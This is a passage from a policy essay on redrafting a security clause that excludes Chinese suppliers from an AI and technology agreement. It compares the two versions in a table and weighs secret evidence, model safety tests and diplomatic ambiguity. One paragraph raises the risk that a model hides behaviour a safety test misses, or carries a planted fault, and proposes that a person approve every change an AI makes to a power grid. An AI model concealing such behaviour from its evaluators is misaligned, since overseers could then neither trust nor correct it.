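5. The US government must give 90 days' notice before it asks to add a product to paragraph 1. The clause ends after two years unless both governments renew it and publish their evidence.

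The exclusion is still a geopolitical alignment condition, since no Chinese-owned company can escape it through good conduct, but it is now openly worded as one. There is a precedent in Chhabra's (2025) testimony for Anthropic in the US Senate, which presented the company's refusal to serve majority-Chinese-owned firms as part of putting American national security first, not as a judgement on each customer's behaviour.

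The two versions treat these suppliers differently:

| Supplier | Original clause | Redraft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese open-weight model that passes the test and runs on the operator's machines | Excluded | Allowed |
| American model that fails the test | Allowed | Excluded until it passes |
| Chinese-owned maker of cooling pumps with no network connection | Excluded | Allowed |
| Chinese-owned maker of network switches | Excluded | Excluded, with a stated reason |

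The biggest gain is that it now matters whether a model passes or fails. Outsiders can tell a safety club from an alignment club by watching what happens to a Chinese model that passes and an American one that fails. The state also keeps more of its suppliers, and can tell Beijing that it has excluded Chinese companies from three kinds of work, not from its whole economy. The exclusion also comes closer to what Advocate General Ćapeta asked European governments to do, which was to assess the particular use of the equipment rather than act on general suspicion.

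These gains take time and money. A clerk can apply the original clause by reading an ownership register, while the redraft needs evaluators, a reviewer and regular renewals. A small state might have to ask Washington to help pay for them, which could make the evaluators less independent.

The list of excluded work would be the most disputed part. American officials might want to add any Chinese model that acts as an agent, even on the operator's own machines, because it could send data off-site. Chinese officials would ask why the ban on network equipment should cover passive equipment such as cables. American makers of network switches would still gain from the exclusion, so a critic could suspect a commercial motive.

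The state might also ask why the clause names only China, since Washington showed in June 2026 that it can interrupt a service too. A more neutral clause would exclude any company whose home government could secretly order it to copy data or stop work. That might well exclude the American companies running the data centre, so Washington would be unlikely to sign it. Naming only China is less neutral but describes the bargain accurately. The state could protect itself against American orders separately, by asking for notice before a cut-off and keeping an open-weight model as a backup.

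### Secrets, hidden faults and useful ambiguity

Better drafting can't make secret evidence public, but letting a reviewer with security clearance see it would partly address the problem. British courts use special advocates, lawyers who examine secret evidence and argue for the person it affects, though they normally can't discuss it with that person. An Indonesian company might not trust a lawyer whom American officials had cleared, and those officials might not clear an Indonesian one. American officials could at least publish how many refusals in each country relied on secret evidence. This would show whether they used secrecy occasionally or for nearly every Chinese company, though not whether any particular refusal was right.

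The safety test could also miss hidden behaviour. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026 that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. This is a good reason not to treat a pass as proof of safety. It applies to American and British models as well as Chinese ones, so the natural response is a rule for all of them. The safety agreement could require, for example, that a person approve every change that any AI system makes to a power grid. A government that thinks China is more likely than others to plant a fault could still exclude Chinese models from the grid, but it should do so in the security exclusion and give its reasons there.

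Ambiguity is harder to argue against, because governments often want it. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States "acknowledged" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China without saying whether it agreed, which let the two governments improve relations despite the dispute. The milder wording of Pax Silica probably helped in a similar way, since India might not have signed if Washington had asked it to name the Chinese vendors it would drop. Washington also benefits from vagueness, because a government that doesn't know what would trigger a cut-off may be more careful to please it.

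Ambiguity does less harm in a declaration of shared aims than in a rule that companies must obey. If a preamble leaves "trusted" undefined, each government can explain the word at home as it likes, but a systems company in Jakarta that wants to bid for a contract needs a definition. Drafters can therefore keep the preamble vague and make the duties precise, as long as the governments agree on the duties. If they disagree about whether members must give up Chinese vendors, precise wording will expose the disagreement, and a member may leave the coalition.
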